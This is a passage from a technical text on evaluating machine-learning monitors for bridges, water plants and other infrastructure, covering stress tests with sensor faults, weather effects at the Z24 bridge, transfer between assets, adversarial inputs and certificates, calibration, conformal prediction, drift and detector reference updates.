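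A water company could do this in a purchase contract by requiring the model to detect any leak above a stated flow within an hour, with a probability of at least 90%, and to raise no more than one false alarm a week. It could test the first requirement by opening hydrants to imitate leaks. As with flaws in steel, 29 detections in 29 trials would be enough, if the trials were independent and realistic. Verifying the second requirement would take about three weeks of leak-free operation without a false alarm.

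## Testing robustness to faults, weather and attack

A leak detector that passes a hydrant test in June may fail in January, or after one of its pressure gauges has drifted. Robustness is how well a model's performance holds under a stated set of changed conditions. Calling a model robust means little unless the vendor lists the conditions. For infrastructure they fall into four groups:

- Natural change: weather, traffic or demand alters how a healthy asset behaves.
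- Sensor failure: the asset behaves as before, but the readings are wrong or missing.
- Transfer: the owner installs the model on a different asset.
- Manipulation: someone alters the data on purpose.

A model can cope well with noisy sensors and still fail in the first frost, so each group needs its own test.

### How a stress test works

Standards such as ISO/IEC 23894 call for robustness tests without specifying which tests to run. *Industrial AI Robustness Card* (Windmann, Lyashenko and colleagues, 2025) provides a procedure and a reporting template for models that use industrial sensor data.

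The tester first defines the operating range by specifying the type of asset, its modes of operation and the environmental conditions. The tester can set limits for each sensor by hand, which is simple but allows combinations that never occur, such as full flow through a closed valve. Alternatively, the tester can estimate how densely the training data cover each region and exclude the sparse ones. A written range also helps the owner notice when live data later fall outside it.

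Next, the tester lists scenarios. The card recommends real data, such as records from one machine or one operating mode, but suggests simulation where near-failures are scarce. The tester also measures how far each scenario's data lie from the training data. If the distance is close to zero, the scenario is probably another sample of ordinary conditions.

In simulated scenarios, the tester injects a sensor fault into good data and increases its severity in steps. Common faults are a constant offset, random noise, dropout (missing readings) and a frozen value. The tester recalculates every metric at each step, which gives a curve of performance against severity. The card then includes the scenario in which the model performs worst and what the owner will do about it.

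A hypothetical detector illustrates such curves. It predicts the normal reading of a strain gauge, and on a healthy bridge the differences between reading and prediction follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The detector raises an alarm if the reading and prediction differ by more than 2.576 units, so its false alarm rate is 1%. A fault in the bridge lowers the reading by 4 units. The table shows the effect of a gauge that reads too high by a fixed amount, or that adds random noise with the given standard deviation.

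| Size of sensor fault (units) | Offset: false alarms | Offset: detection | Noise: false alarms | Noise: detection |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1% | 92% | 1% | 92% |
| 0.5 | 2% | 82% | 2% | 90% |
| 1 | 6% | 66% | 7% | 84% |
| 2 | 28% | 28% | 25% | 74% |
| 3 | 66% | 6% | 42% | 69% |

With an offset of 3 units, the detector raises alarms on most healthy readings and hardly any faulty ones. An offset in the other direction would make this fault easier to detect, so a tester has to test both directions.

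The owner can use the curve to set a maintenance schedule. If detection must stay above 80%, the offset must not exceed about 0.58 units. A gauge that drifts by 0.1 units a month would then need recalibrating about every five months.

A frozen gauge is harder to notice. If it sticks at a normal value, this detector raises no false alarms and misses every fault, so a test on healthy data alone would show an improvement. Dropout has the same effect if the software fills the gaps with an average value.

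Suppose the tester tries an offset of 2 units, noise of 2 units and a gauge that is frozen half the time. The detection rates are 28%, 74% and 46%, with a mean of 49%. Adding three harmless scenarios would raise the mean to 71% without any change to the detector, but the worst result would still be 28%. A report should therefore give the worst scenario beside the mean. It should also give the highest severity tested, because a vendor can improve the worst result by stopping the test at a lower severity.

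The card has had little testing so far. Windmann and colleagues filled it in for one model, which forecasts the penicillin concentration in a simulated fermentation process. This example doesn't show how much work the card would take to fill in for a water network with a thousand old sensors. The card also covers only the model, not the hardware and people around it, and largely leaves out explainability and security.

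### Accurate models that cope badly with faults

Most systematic stress tests of industrial models concern forecasting. These tests matter for monitoring because many detectors forecast the next readings and raise an alarm when the actual readings differ.

Windmann, Boschmann and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Robustness*, tested nine types of forecasting model on six datasets, including the SWaT water treatment data. They disturbed a tenth of the sensors in ten ways, including offsets, noise, missing data and frozen values. For each disturbance d, severity s runs from 0 to 1, and the robustness score is the average of this ratio over all severities:

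R_d = average over s of (error on clean data / error on data disturbed at severity s)

A score of 1 means that the disturbance does no harm. The overall score multiplies the ten results together, so one complete failure brings it close to zero. But an overall score of 0.35 could result from either ten losses of 10% each or one severe failure.

The most accurate model, DLinear, was also the least robust. This simple linear model had an average error of 0.26 on clean test data and a robustness score of 0.28. LSTM, an older type of neural network that processes readings one after another, had the highest robustness score (0.64) but an error of 0.50. The scores varied widely between datasets, so the order of the models in between is uncertain.

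DLinear may still be the better choice, because its error could almost double under a fault before it reached LSTM's error on clean data. A robustness ratio alone can mislead as much as a headline accuracy figure. A model that ignored the sensors and always forecast the long-run average would score close to 1 for robustness but be useless.

*Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (Windmann, Wittenberg and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark from the same group, reports three figures for each model: its error on clean data, its error in its worst fault scenario, and the ratio of the two. The data cover air quality, a wind turbine, an electricity transformer and road traffic. The eight fault scenarios include offsets of up to 0.75 standard deviations, noise of up to 1 standard deviation, a sensor frozen for up to the whole input, and a gap covering up to half of it. On the wind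 turbine data, two models slightly beat a recurrent network called GRU when the data were clean, but GRU had the lowest error under faults. On the traffic data, the model with the lowest clean error had the second-largest relative loss of accuracy.

The researchers also tried seven ways of making models more robust, and none worked in every case. One was to add faults to the training data, using different types of fault for training and testing to avoid leakage. This helped on the traffic data in all three repetitions, but on the air quality and turbine data it helped in some repetitions and did harm in others. Another method rescales each stretch of input by its own average and spread. It made the relative loss under faults worse on all four datasets, but it lowered the clean error on two, so an engineer who looked only at clean error would have adopted it.

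Each scenario's score is an average over mild and severe faults, so a model can perform worse than its "worst scenario" score. Windmann and colleagues also injected only one type of fault at a time, while a storm can disable several sensors and add noise to the rest. They see the benchmark as a way to screen models before the owner tests them on faults recorded at the site.

### The Z24 bridge

Weather is harder to simulate than a faulty gauge because it changes the structure itself. The best-known evidence comes from the Z24, a concrete road bridge over the motorway between Bern and Zürich. It was in fairly good condition but had to make way for new railway tracks, according to ISHMII's *Bridge Z24*. Engineers could therefore monitor it for most of a year and then damage it on purpose before its demolition at the end of 1998.

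*Towards extraction of vibration-based damage indicators* (Limongelli, Chatzi and colleagues, 2016) describes how 16 accelerometers recorded the bridge's vibration every hour while other sensors measured conditions such as temperature. Some accelerometers drifted considerably and a few failed.

The engineers then carried out fifteen progressive damage tests, described in *Modal Identification and Damage Detection on a Concrete Highway Bridge*. They lowered one pier, by 95 mm at one stage, and later cut some of the tendons, the steel cables that hold the concrete in compression. According to *Z24 bridge damage detection tests*, they increased each kind of damage in steps until they could detect it reliably or the bridge became unsafe. They measured the bridge's vibration before and after each test.

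Damage makes a bridge less stiff, which lowers its natural frequencies, while cold raises them. *One year monitoring of the Z24 bridge* attributes the effect of cold to frozen soil around the supports and a change in the stiffness of the material. Air temperatures at the site ranged from −9 °C to 36 °C. *On the application of topological data analysis* (2022) reports that temperature affected the natural frequencies by about 30% and damage by about 7%. Limongelli and colleagues also found that temperature had the larger effect, and that the damage was visible mainly in the second of the four frequencies they tracked.

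### A detector trained on one season

The Z24 frequencies follow temperature along two straight lines, with a much steeper slope below freezing. A made-up bridge with the same pattern might have a natural frequency, set to 100 at 0 °C, that falls by 0.25 for each degree above freezing and rises by 2 for each degree below. Its frequency would range from 91 at 36 °C to 118 at −9 °C, so the highest value would be about 30% above the lowest.

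Suppose an owner trains a detector on data from May to September, when the frequency stays between 91 and 98. The first hard frost raises it to 118, and the detector sounds an alarm every hour until the thaw. If the owner retrains the detector on a full year of data, any value from 91 to 118 counts as normal. The false alarms stop, but damage that lowers the frequency by 7% goes unnoticed for much of the year. On a day at −5 °C, for example, such damage would lower the frequency from 110 to 102, which is normal for a bridge just below freezing.

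The usual remedy is to predict the frequency from the temperature and monitor the prediction error. Peeters and De Roeck (2001) fitted models to data from the Z24 bridge while it was healthy, and treated a frequency outside the model's confidence interval as a sign that something other than temperature had changed it. Limongelli and colleagues present a later version, which predicts the combined behaviour of four natural frequencies from seven temperature measurements. Its errors stayed within limits before the damage, apart from isolated outliers, and showed a lasting shift afterwards.

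Even this remedy needs data from the cold season. On the made-up bridge, a model fitted only to summer data would continue the gentle slope below freezing and predict 102 at −9 °C, but the healthy bridge would actually measure 118. The error is nearly twice the effect of the damage. At about −4 °C, the damaged bridge would match the prediction almost exactly, and the detector would classify it as healthy.

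The later Z24 model avoided this problem because its training data covered the first eight months of monitoring. Those months included a winter, since the monitoring lasted almost a year and the damage tests took place in August and September.

A random split can hide a detector's weakness in cold weather, because it puts some cold-weather observations in both the training and test sets. *On robust risk-based active-learning algorithms for enhanced decision support* (2022) uses a Z24 record in which the effects of cold are clearest between observations 1,200 and 1,500, and the damage begins at observation 3,476. Training on the first 1,000 observations and testing on the rest would be closer to what an owner faces in the first year.

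Temperature can also remove a measurement. *Tracking the normal modes of an overpass highway bridge* (2025) compares two surveys of a bridge in use, made at temperatures more than 20 °C apart. The natural frequencies had changed, and one lengthwise vibration had disappeared, which the study attributes to expansion of the deck. A detector that needed the frequency of that vibration would have been missing an input.

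### Tests on bridges in service

Yan's test on the healthy Chillon viaduct covered air temperatures from 7 to 26 °C. The linear detector had a false alarm rate of 0.6%, compared with 5.9% for the neural network. With eleven sensors and a decision every minute, even the linear detector would raise about 88 false alarms a day.

The test was also easier than it looks because Yan randomly assigned ten-minute records from a single spring to training and testing, so the detector had already trained on similar weather. The records included no frost, and frost caused the largest changes at the Z24 bridge. For the KW51 railway bridge, Yan compared one January with another so that temperature effects could not be mistaken for damage. The comparison is fair, but it provides no evidence about false alarms in summer.

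Yan's results also depended on adjusting the method to each bridge. The first version processed vibration from all three bridges the same way and detected neither the deficient connections at KW51 nor the fracture at Vänersborg. Yan then narrowed the frequency bins for KW51 to suit the known effect of the repairs. An owner whose bridge has no documented damage would have to guess this setting, so the detection rate at a new site would probably be lower than the 35% at KW51.

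Two studies by employees of a Norwegian sensor company found large differences between detectors and between sensors. In *Detecting the Unexpected*, Jaiswal, Hellum and Heiberg (2026) tested three detectors on eleven days of data that included an accident on a bridge. Two detectors flagged five moments each but missed the accident. The third, which looks for readings with few close neighbours, flagged it. This is weak evidence that the third method is better, because there was only one accident and the researchers identified its time by looking through the same sensor data.

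The second study, *Smart Sensing for Safer Bridges* (Jaiswal, Hellum and Heiberg, 2026), was a small stress test that added 18 artificial disturbances to each of three strain signals from a bridge. The disturbances were spikes, short events and lasting shifts, each at three strengths. A detector called Isolation Forest, which looks for readings that are easy to separate from the rest, caught all 18 on one signal, 13 on another and none on the third. If the 18 trials were independent, catching none would show with 95% confidence that the detection rate on that signal is below about 15%. The average detection rate of 57% is therefore not representative of any of the three signals. Jaiswal and colleagues acknowledge that the artificial disturbances may not resemble real damage.

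### Moving a model to another asset

Owners would like to train a model on one well-studied bridge and use it on fifty others. In bearing tests by Vieira and colleagues, one network scored 98.6% on bearings it had trained on and 54.3% on new ones from the same test rig, which suggests that a bridge model could also be much less accurate on bridges it hasn't seen. Bridges differ more than bearings of the same type do. Each has its own spans, supports and soil, so the same frequency can be normal on one bridge and a sign of damage on the next.

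Transfer learning is meant to correct for such differences. A common method shifts and stretches the data from the new bridge until they resemble the data from the old one, then applies the old model. Poole, Dervilis and colleagues (2025) explain in *Active transfer learning for structural health monitoring* that without inspection results from the new bridge, this method can only match the overall distributions. That works if both datasets contain similar proportions of healthy and damaged cases, but a newly monitored bridge usually supplies only healthy ones.

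Suppose the old bridge vibrates at 4.00 Hz when healthy and 3.72 Hz when damaged. Half of its data come from each state, so the average is 3.86 Hz. The new bridge is healthy and vibrates at 5.00 Hz. Matching the averages maps 5.00 Hz to 3.86 Hz, halfway between the old bridge's healthy and damaged frequencies, so the old model will classify the new bridge as damaged about half the time. Matching only the healthy data would map 5.00 Hz to 4.00 Hz and avoid the error, provided someone has confirmed that the new bridge is healthy.

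Using the old data can leave a model worse than training on the new asset's data alone, which researchers call negative transfer. An owner can test for this by training one model with the old data and one without, then comparing their errors on labelled cases from the new asset. This is difficult because the new asset rarely has labelled examples of damage.

Poole and colleagues therefore combine transfer between bridges with a rule for choosing when to inspect. The model requests an inspection when the result would be most informative and uses the result to correct the match between the bridges. This reduced the number of inspections needed to train a classifier in tests on three laboratory-scale bridges with different support positions, under several damage states and a range of environmental conditions. The approach is promising, but laboratory bridges carry no traffic, and their builders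 know exactly how they are damaged.

The same kind of test works for image models. An owner can train a crack detector on pictures of some bridges, then report one score for those bridges and another for different bridges photographed with another camera. A single score on mixed pictures would not show whether the model had learned to recognize cracks or just the bridges it was trained on.

### Deliberate manipulation and certificates

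An attacker chooses the change that does the most harm. Researchers usually simulate this with an adversarial input, which is a reading or image altered slightly to make the model give the wrong answer. They limit the alteration, for example to 1% of each sensor's range, and use an algorithm to search for the most damaging change within that limit. They also have to state what the attacker knows and controls, because someone with a copy of the model can search much more efficiently than someone who can only watch for alarms.

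Even if the search finds no alteration that changes the model's output, a better search might find one. A certificate rules this out for a particular input, because it is a mathematical proof that no alteration within the bound can change the output.

For Yan's linear detector, the proof takes a few lines. Its anomaly score e is the mean square of the residual, and taking the residual is a projection, which can never make an alteration larger. If x is the image and δ the alteration, it follows that:

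|√e(x + δ) − √e(x)| ≤ root mean square of δ

The alarm threshold for KW51 is 0.00055, whose square root is 0.0235. If a minute of data from the deficient bridge scores 0.00080, whose square root is 0.0283, an attacker using any method must change the image by at least the difference between the two roots to silence the alarm. That difference is a root mean square change of 0.0048 per pixel, on a scale where pixel values run from about 0 to 1.

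But 0.0048 is a very small change. A warm afternoon could move a natural frequency by 0.05 Hz. If that changes two of the image's 200 columns by 0.1, the root mean square change is 0.01, twice the certified amount. The certificate also covers only this one minute of data. It does not show that the original output was right, or that the detector can recognise other damage.

Certificates for neural networks are harder to produce. Some methods calculate cautious limits on each layer's output in turn, but these often become too loose to be useful in large networks. Another method, randomised smoothing, runs the model on many noisy copies of the input and combines the results. Its guarantee for a classifier holds with a stated probability, such as 99.9%. For each size of alteration, researchers can then report certified accuracy, the share of test cases that the model labels correctly and that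 provably keep their label.

The size of an alteration is also a poor measure of many attacks on infrastructure. An attacker who replays yesterday's readings from a water plant may change every value by a large amount, yet each one will still look normal. Certificates of robustness to small changes do not cover changes this large, and a detector that receives only the replayed data is unlikely to detect the attack. An independent sensor that the attacker cannot reach is a better defence.

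### Worst-case or realistic tests

Researchers disagree about whether infrastructure models need adversarial tests. Windmann and colleagues argue in the robustness card and *Quantifying Robustness* that adversarial changes rarely occur in practice, and that a formal guarantee often leaves engineers unsure which real disturbances a model can tolerate, so they prefer realistic stress tests. Technical standards such as ISO/IEC 24029-2 emphasize formal verification and worst-case guarantees more.

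There is a strong case for realistic tests where nobody is trying to cause a failure. Data from the Z24 bridge show that an ordinary winter can change a bridge's vibration more than serious damage does, and certifying a model against tiny input changes would not have revealed this. How often a condition occurs also matters, and worst-case tests ignore it.

The argument is weaker for water plants and power grids, where attackers exist. Suppose one in a million combinations of sensor errors would hide an overflowing tank. A tester who tries 10,000 combinations at random has a 1% chance of finding a harmful one, but an attacker will search for one deliberately. The EU's AI Act also requires high-risk systems to resist inputs designed to fool them, so some vendors will have to test for this anyway.

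Testing a model against attacks cannot replace testing it against sensor faults, or the reverse. The 2026 forecasting benchmark by Windmann and colleagues included adversarial training, in which a model trains on the most damaging small changes that an algorithm can find. This training reduced the relative loss from sensor faults on the air quality and turbine data, where noise did the most harm, but increased it on the traffic data, where missing and frozen readings did the most harm.

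An owner can also combine the two by searching for the worst case among realistic faults. If any two of ten strain gauges might drift by up to 0.58 units in either direction, there are 45 pairs and four combinations of direction for each pair. A computer can test all 180 cases at the full 0.58 units and report the worst. Smaller drifts could occasionally do more harm, so some of those are worth testing too.

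## Uncertainty and drift after deployment

Stress tests end when the model goes into service, but the asset, its sensors and its surroundings keep changing. An operator who acts on the model's outputs needs to know how likely each one is to be wrong, and needs a warning when that estimate goes out of date.

### Good ranking, wrong probabilities

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. Halving every score leaves it unchanged, so a model can rank faulty windows above normal ones and still output probabilities that are far too high or too low. This matters when an owner sets the alarm threshold by cost, at a fault probability of 1 / (1 + R).

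A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies. Of all the windows to which it gives an 80% chance of a fault, about 80% should be faulty. *Fault detection and diagnosis for the engine electrical system* (2025), a study of a simulated motor-driven valve for a space launcher, defines two common measures. For the expected calibration error, a tester sorts the cases into bins by stated probability and averages the gaps:

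calibration error = Σ (share of cases in bin) × |observed fault rate − mean stated probability|

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for a fault and 0 otherwise:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (yᵢ − pᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. Suppose a model gives 20 windows a 90% chance of a fault, and 10 of them are faulty. It gives another 80 windows a 20% chance, and 4 are faulty. The table compares this model with a corrected version that assigns each group its observed fault rate, and with a model that assigns every window the overall fault rate.

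| Stated probabilities | Calibration error | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 90% and 20% | 0.20 | 0.138 | 0.80 |
| 50% and 5% (corrected) | 0 | 0.088 | 0.80 |
| 14% for every window | 0 | 0.120 | 0.50 |

If a miss is five times as bad as a false alarm, the alarm threshold is a fault probability of about 17%. The original model's estimates exceed it on all 100 windows, which produces 86 false alarms. The corrected model raises 10 false alarms and misses 4 faults, which together do as much harm as 30 false alarms. The model in the last row is useless, although it has no calibration error and a better Brier score than the original model. Reports should therefore give a detection rate alongside calibration figures.

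Engineers can correct a model's scores by fitting a curve from them to the observed fault frequencies on separate data. The correction is reliable only while the share of faults stays the same. In the valve study, 75% of the calibration data were faulty. On test data with the same share of faults, the curve reduced the calibration error from 0.041 to 0.008. On a second test set with only 14% faulty data, it only reduced the error from 0.439 to 0.403. Removing one type of valve movement from that set restored both the original share of faults and the calibration. This supports the explanation that the lower share of faults caused the error, although the removal also changed the mix of movements.

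If only the base rate has changed, from p to p′, a simple formula corrects the stated probability through its odds (the probability of a fault divided by the probability of no fault):

new odds = old odds × [p′ / (1 − p′)] / [p / (1 − p)]

If a model is calibrated on data in which 75% of cases are faulty, its stated 95% probability of a fault corresponds to about 51% where 14% of cases are faulty, and to about 0.06% where one case in 10,000 is faulty. To use the formula, the owner has to know the new base rate, which the valve researchers found difficult to estimate.

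Raising the valve detector's alarm threshold from 75% to 92% cut its false alarms from 21 to one across the two test sets, but the share of faults it missed rose from about 30% to 40%.

### Interval coverage and conformal prediction

A model that predicts a quantity, such as the pressure in a pipe, can output an interval instead of a probability. Interval coverage is the share of cases in which the true value falls inside the interval. If 87 of 100 intervals contain the true pressure, coverage is 87%, which is slightly low for intervals intended to cover 90%. Width also matters, because an interval from zero to the pipe's maximum pressure would always contain the true value but would be useless.

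Conformal prediction is a way of choosing intervals to reach a stated coverage with any model. Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain the most widely used version, split conformal prediction. With 99 calibration cases and a target error of 10%, it works as follows:

1. Set aside 99 cases with known outcomes that the model did not train on.
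2. Give each case a score that is larger when the prediction is worse, such as the absolute difference between predicted and measured pressure.
3. Sort the scores and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where n is the number of scores and α is the target error. Here that is 100 × 0.9, so the threshold is the 90th smallest score.
4. For a new case, include every value whose score would not exceed the threshold. If the threshold is 0.3 bar and the model predicts 4.0 bar, the interval runs from 3.7 to 4.3 bar.

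If the new case comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. Ninety of those places are within the threshold, so the interval contains the true value with 90% probability. This holds even for a poor model, but its intervals will be wide.

The same procedure can set an alarm threshold from the anomaly scores of normal windows, in which case α is the false alarm rate. This limits false alarms but does not guarantee that faults will be detected. A detector that decides every minute and is allowed one false alarm a day has an α of 1/1,440, which requires at least 1,439 normal windows. One day supplies about that many, but they share the same weather and traffic, so they are far from independent. The valve researchers set a 1% threshold from overlapping windows and acknowledge that the guarantee does not strictly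 apply.

The guarantee is also an average over all cases. *From fleet trajectories to single-cell promises* (Liu, 2026) applied it to 124 lithium battery cells. The 90% intervals had 90.6% coverage across the fleet, but over repeated random splits the worst cell's median coverage was 64%, and 28% of cells were below 85%. A company with fifty pumps should therefore ask for the coverage on each pump.

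### What drift does to the guarantee

The step about the 100 places assumes that the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling them would make no statistical difference. Drift breaks this assumption. *Conformal prediction beyond exchangeability* (2022) proves that the loss of coverage is limited by how far the calibration data differ from the new case, but an operator seldom knows how large that difference is.

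*Conformal Prediction with Stable Measurement Mechanisms* (Choi, 2026) measured the loss of coverage on air-quality data. The model used cheap sensors to predict a reference instrument's carbon monoxide readings, with intervals meant to contain 90% of them. Choi calibrated the intervals on one period and used them in another, and the table gives the resulting coverage.

| Calibration period → period of use | No correction | Correction without new outcomes | Recalibration with new outcomes |
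|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Weekdays → weekends | 86.7% | 89.4% | 89.2% |
| Spring → autumn | 75.1% | 70.8% | 89.9% |
| Early spring → early spring a year later | 43.7% | 49.1% | 88.6% |

The correction in the middle column uses only the new sensor readings and assumes that the sensors still respond to the gas as they did before. It worked for weekends but made the autumn intervals worse. The largest loss of coverage came between similar seasons, so the time of year is probably not the main cause. Sensor ageing is a plausible cause, since the dataset's documentation reports sensor drift, but Choi could not separate it from other explanations. The original intervals were narrow but wrong more than half the time. Recalibration restored the coverage, but the intervals a year later had to be about 3.5 times as wide.

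Recalibration can also run continuously. *OmniST* (2026) combines a threshold based on recent errors with an adaptive rule that changes the target error after every prediction:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here errₜ is 1 if the interval missed the true value and 0 otherwise, and γ sets the step size. With a 10% target, a miss lowers αₜ by 0.9γ, which widens the next interval, and a hit raises it by 0.1γ. The steps cancel only when one interval in ten misses, so the long-run miss rate approaches 10% under any kind of drift.

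The rule needs the true outcome of each prediction. The next pressure reading arrives within a minute, but a predicted fault may not be confirmed or ruled out until an inspection years later. Even a quick reading may be wrong because the gauge has drifted or an attacker has falsified the data, and the intervals will then widen to fit false readings. *Conformal Prediction-Driven Adaptive Sampling for Digital Water Twins* (2025) reports 90.1% coverage against a 90% target in a simulated water network, but identifies sensor drift as a possible problem in real use.

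### Passing uncertain cases to a person

A model can also abstain, withholding a decision and passing the case to a person when its uncertainty exceeds a limit. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) traces the idea back to 1957. Researchers evaluate abstention by plotting how the error on decided cases changes with the share of cases the model decides. They often call this share "coverage", which is unrelated to interval coverage.

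*From Sensors to Silicon* (2026) gives such a curve for a model that diagnoses faults in networked sensor devices. The table's last column converts the model's error rates into counts.

| Share decided by the model | Error among decided cases | Wrong decisions per 1,000 cases |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 100% | 8.2% | 82 |
| 90% | 5.6% | 50 |
| 80% | 3.2% | 26 |
| 70% | 2.1% | 15 |
| 50% | 0.9% | 5 |

The first 100 cases passed to a person contain about 32 of the model's errors. Reducing the share of cases the model handles from 70% to 50% passes on another 200 cases but removes only about ten errors. People also make mistakes, so the total error will be higher than the figures in the last column.

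Operator workload limits how often a model can abstain. A detector that makes a decision every minute and refers 10% of them to an operator would send 144 cases a day, which is the entire alarm allowance in the EEMUA guide. Abstention is therefore more practical for a model that diagnoses faults after an alarm than for one that screens every minute of data.

Having an operator review just the uncertain cases works only if those are the cases the model gets wrong, and this can stop being true after drift. *Neutrosophic Ensemble Classification for Uncertainty-Aware Bearing Fault Detection* (Leyva-Vazquez, Rumbaut Rangel and colleagues, 2026) tested a combination of three models on bearings running at a speed absent from the training data. Accuracy fell to 40.6%, worse than the 50.0% from always giving the most common answer, and it was even lower at two other unseen speeds. Among cases where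 the combined model was confident, 63.7% of its answers were wrong when the three models disagreed, and 28.2% were wrong even when they agreed. An operator who reviewed only the uncertain cases would have accepted many wrong diagnoses.

### Five detectors on three industrial datasets

*Where Does Detection Fail?* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most detailed evidence on drift in plant monitoring. It analyzes saved outputs from five detectors on SWaT, WADI and a third testbed, HAI, which partly simulates power generation. GDN, FuSAGNet and TranAD are deep learning models, NSIBF combines a neural network with a statistical filter, and GeCo derives a model of the process from normal operation.

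Shi and colleagues reduce each detector's residuals at a given moment to one number, the residual energy:

e = ½ (r − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (r − μ)

Here r is the list of residuals, μ is their average in normal training data, and Σ is their covariance, which records how much each residual varies and which ones vary together. If the residuals are unrelated, e is half the sum of their squared deviations from μ, with each deviation measured in that residual's own standard deviations, so the same deviation adds less to e when it comes from a noisy sensor than from a steady one. If two neighbouring pressure gauges normally err in the same direction, e is also high when one errs upwards and the other downwards, even if both errors are small. Together, μ and Σ define normal operation for the detector.

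The researchers set each alarm threshold at the 99th percentile of energy in normal training data, which should flag about 1% of normal readings. On SWaT, four of the detectors flagged 78.3–80.3% of normal test readings, while GeCo flagged 1.3%. Because attacks make up only about 12% of SWaT readings, only about 14% of the readings that GDN flagged would belong to an attack, hardly better than the 12% for an alarm that is always on.

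Three of the four failing detectors still ranked attacks well, with AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85. Their scores had risen for both normal and attack readings, so attacks still tended to score higher, but the threshold no longer separated the two. The fourth, TranAD, had an AUROC of 0.43, which is worse than chance. These figures apply to the energy measure, and the detectors' original scoring rules might have given different alarms. Shi and colleagues did not use point adjustment.

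### Checking the reference without labels

To find out whether a reference is out of date, Shi and colleagues calculate a ratio that needs no attack labels:

D = median over all hours of (median energy in the hour / (p/2))

When the reference fits, the expected average energy of p residuals is p/2. Taking medians keeps a few extreme readings or a short attack from skewing the result. The rule is to keep the reference if D is below 3, investigate an update if D is above 10, and make no recommendation in between.

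On SWaT, D was 0.18 for GeCo and between 62.5 and about 8,700 for the other four. On WADI, it reached the tens of millions for the three deep learning models. The researchers chose the limits of 3 and 10 using GDN and then applied them to the other detectors. No case fell between 1.94 and 62.5, so the study did not test how well these limits work for borderline cases.

Every hour, the update recalculates μ and Σ from a 12-hour window that ended an hour earlier. A guard skips the update if more than 20% of the previous hour's readings exceeded an alarm threshold. The table gives the mean AUROC for three policies.

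| Policy | All 15 combinations | Without GDN |
|---|---:|---:|
| Never update | 0.751 | 0.759 |
| Always update | 0.759 | 0.747 |
| Update only where D exceeds 10 | 0.809 | 0.805 |

All eight combinations that the rule did not select would have lost AUROC if updated. Of the seven it selected, four improved and three got slightly worse. But the three deep learning models on WADI account for about 97% of the net gain from selective updating. The same change in one plant probably affected all three, so the evidence is weaker than the total of fifteen combinations suggests. The rule also used D from the complete recording, which an operator would not have until the recording ended.

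Even when D is low, the alarm threshold may no longer give the intended false alarm rate. On HAI, D for GDN was 0.9, but in a separate test on that dataset, a threshold set for 0.5% false alarms gave 2.2%. An older scoring rule gave 0.51% on the same residuals, although it ranked attacks less well.

### How an update absorbs an attack

By the final hour of SWaT's ten-hour attack, attack data make up about eight of the twelve hours that the update uses to calculate what is normal. The attack readings then have low energy, and normal readings may look abnormal once the attack stops. GeCo started with the best reference, but its AUROC fell from 0.887 to 0.518 with the update.

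The guard on reference updates helps only if the detector already reacts strongly to the attack. FuSAGNet's AUROC was 0.848 with the original reference, 0.709 with unguarded updates and 0.920 with guarded ones. The guard made no difference for TranAD. It also expires after 24 skipped updates, so the detector will eventually treat a leak that lasts for days as normal.

A smaller change is to keep the reference and recalculate only the alarm threshold, using the 99th percentile of the last 12 hours. The table gives each approach's detection rate and then its false alarm rate on SWaT.

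| Detector | Original threshold | Recent threshold only | Guarded update |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GDN | 93% / 80% | 16% / 10% | 35% / 1.3% |
| FuSAGNet | 95% / 79% | 20% / 2.0% | 71% / 1.4% |
| TranAD | 93% / 78% | 1% / 2.2% | 7% / 2.1% |
| NSIBF | 94% / 80% | 71% / 3.3% | 40% / 4.7% |
| GeCo | 69% / 1.3% | 16% / 0.7% | 5% / 1.2% |

A new threshold is clearly the better repair for NSIBF, and a guarded update is better for GDN and FuSAGNet. GeCo needed neither. Either change would have removed most of its ability to detect attacks, but an operator who looked only at false alarms would have approved both.

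The rule transferred poorly to batch processes. Shi and colleagues tested it on recordings of faults in a batch distillation plant, using five-minute blocks for the check and a ten-minute window for the updates. The rule selected 17 recordings for an update. Results improved on 5 of them, got worse on 8 and hardly changed on 4. A batch passes through heating, separation and cooling, so a high energy may reflect a new stage, and a ten-minute window may hold data from the wrong stage or from the fault itself. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers could not isolate the cause because they changed both the type of process and the time scale. Owners of pumping stations that start and stop, or of bridges that open, should also be careful with the rule.

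### What an operator can monitor without inspections

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 studies, distinguishes data drift, in which the inputs change, from concept drift, in which the same inputs correspond to different outcomes. True outcomes are often unavailable after deployment, so operators commonly track changes in the model's inputs and outputs instead.

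Label-free measures cannot detect a change in the relationship between inputs and outcomes if the inputs stay the same. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026), a study of lending models, altered the outcomes of loans but left the applicants' data alone. Every label-free measure stayed exactly the same because none of them uses outcomes. The equivalent on a pump would be a new type of bearing for which a previously harmless vibration pattern is a sign of damage.

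Label-free measures also raise warnings about harmless changes. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) followed eight supply chain models through the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. Standard drift measures flagged all eight, but the loss of coverage ranged from under 1% to over 70%, and the size of the measured drift barely predicted it. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes a monitor that uses disagreement between models and is meant to ignore harmless changes. Its guarantees depend on assumptions about the drift, and its detection rate varied noticeably from run to run.

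A sensible plan therefore combines cheap continuous checks with some inspections, as in the table.

| What to track | Data needed | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Missing, frozen or out-of-range readings | Live readings | A gauge that drifts within its normal range |
| Typical anomaly score per hour | Live readings and the stored reference | A fault that hardly changes the score |
| Alarms per week, and share of cases passed to a person | Alarm log | A fall in detections that extra false alarms hide |
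| Coverage of forecast intervals | The next reading | A false reading that the forecast follows |
| Precision | Inspection of alarms | Every fault that raised no alarm |
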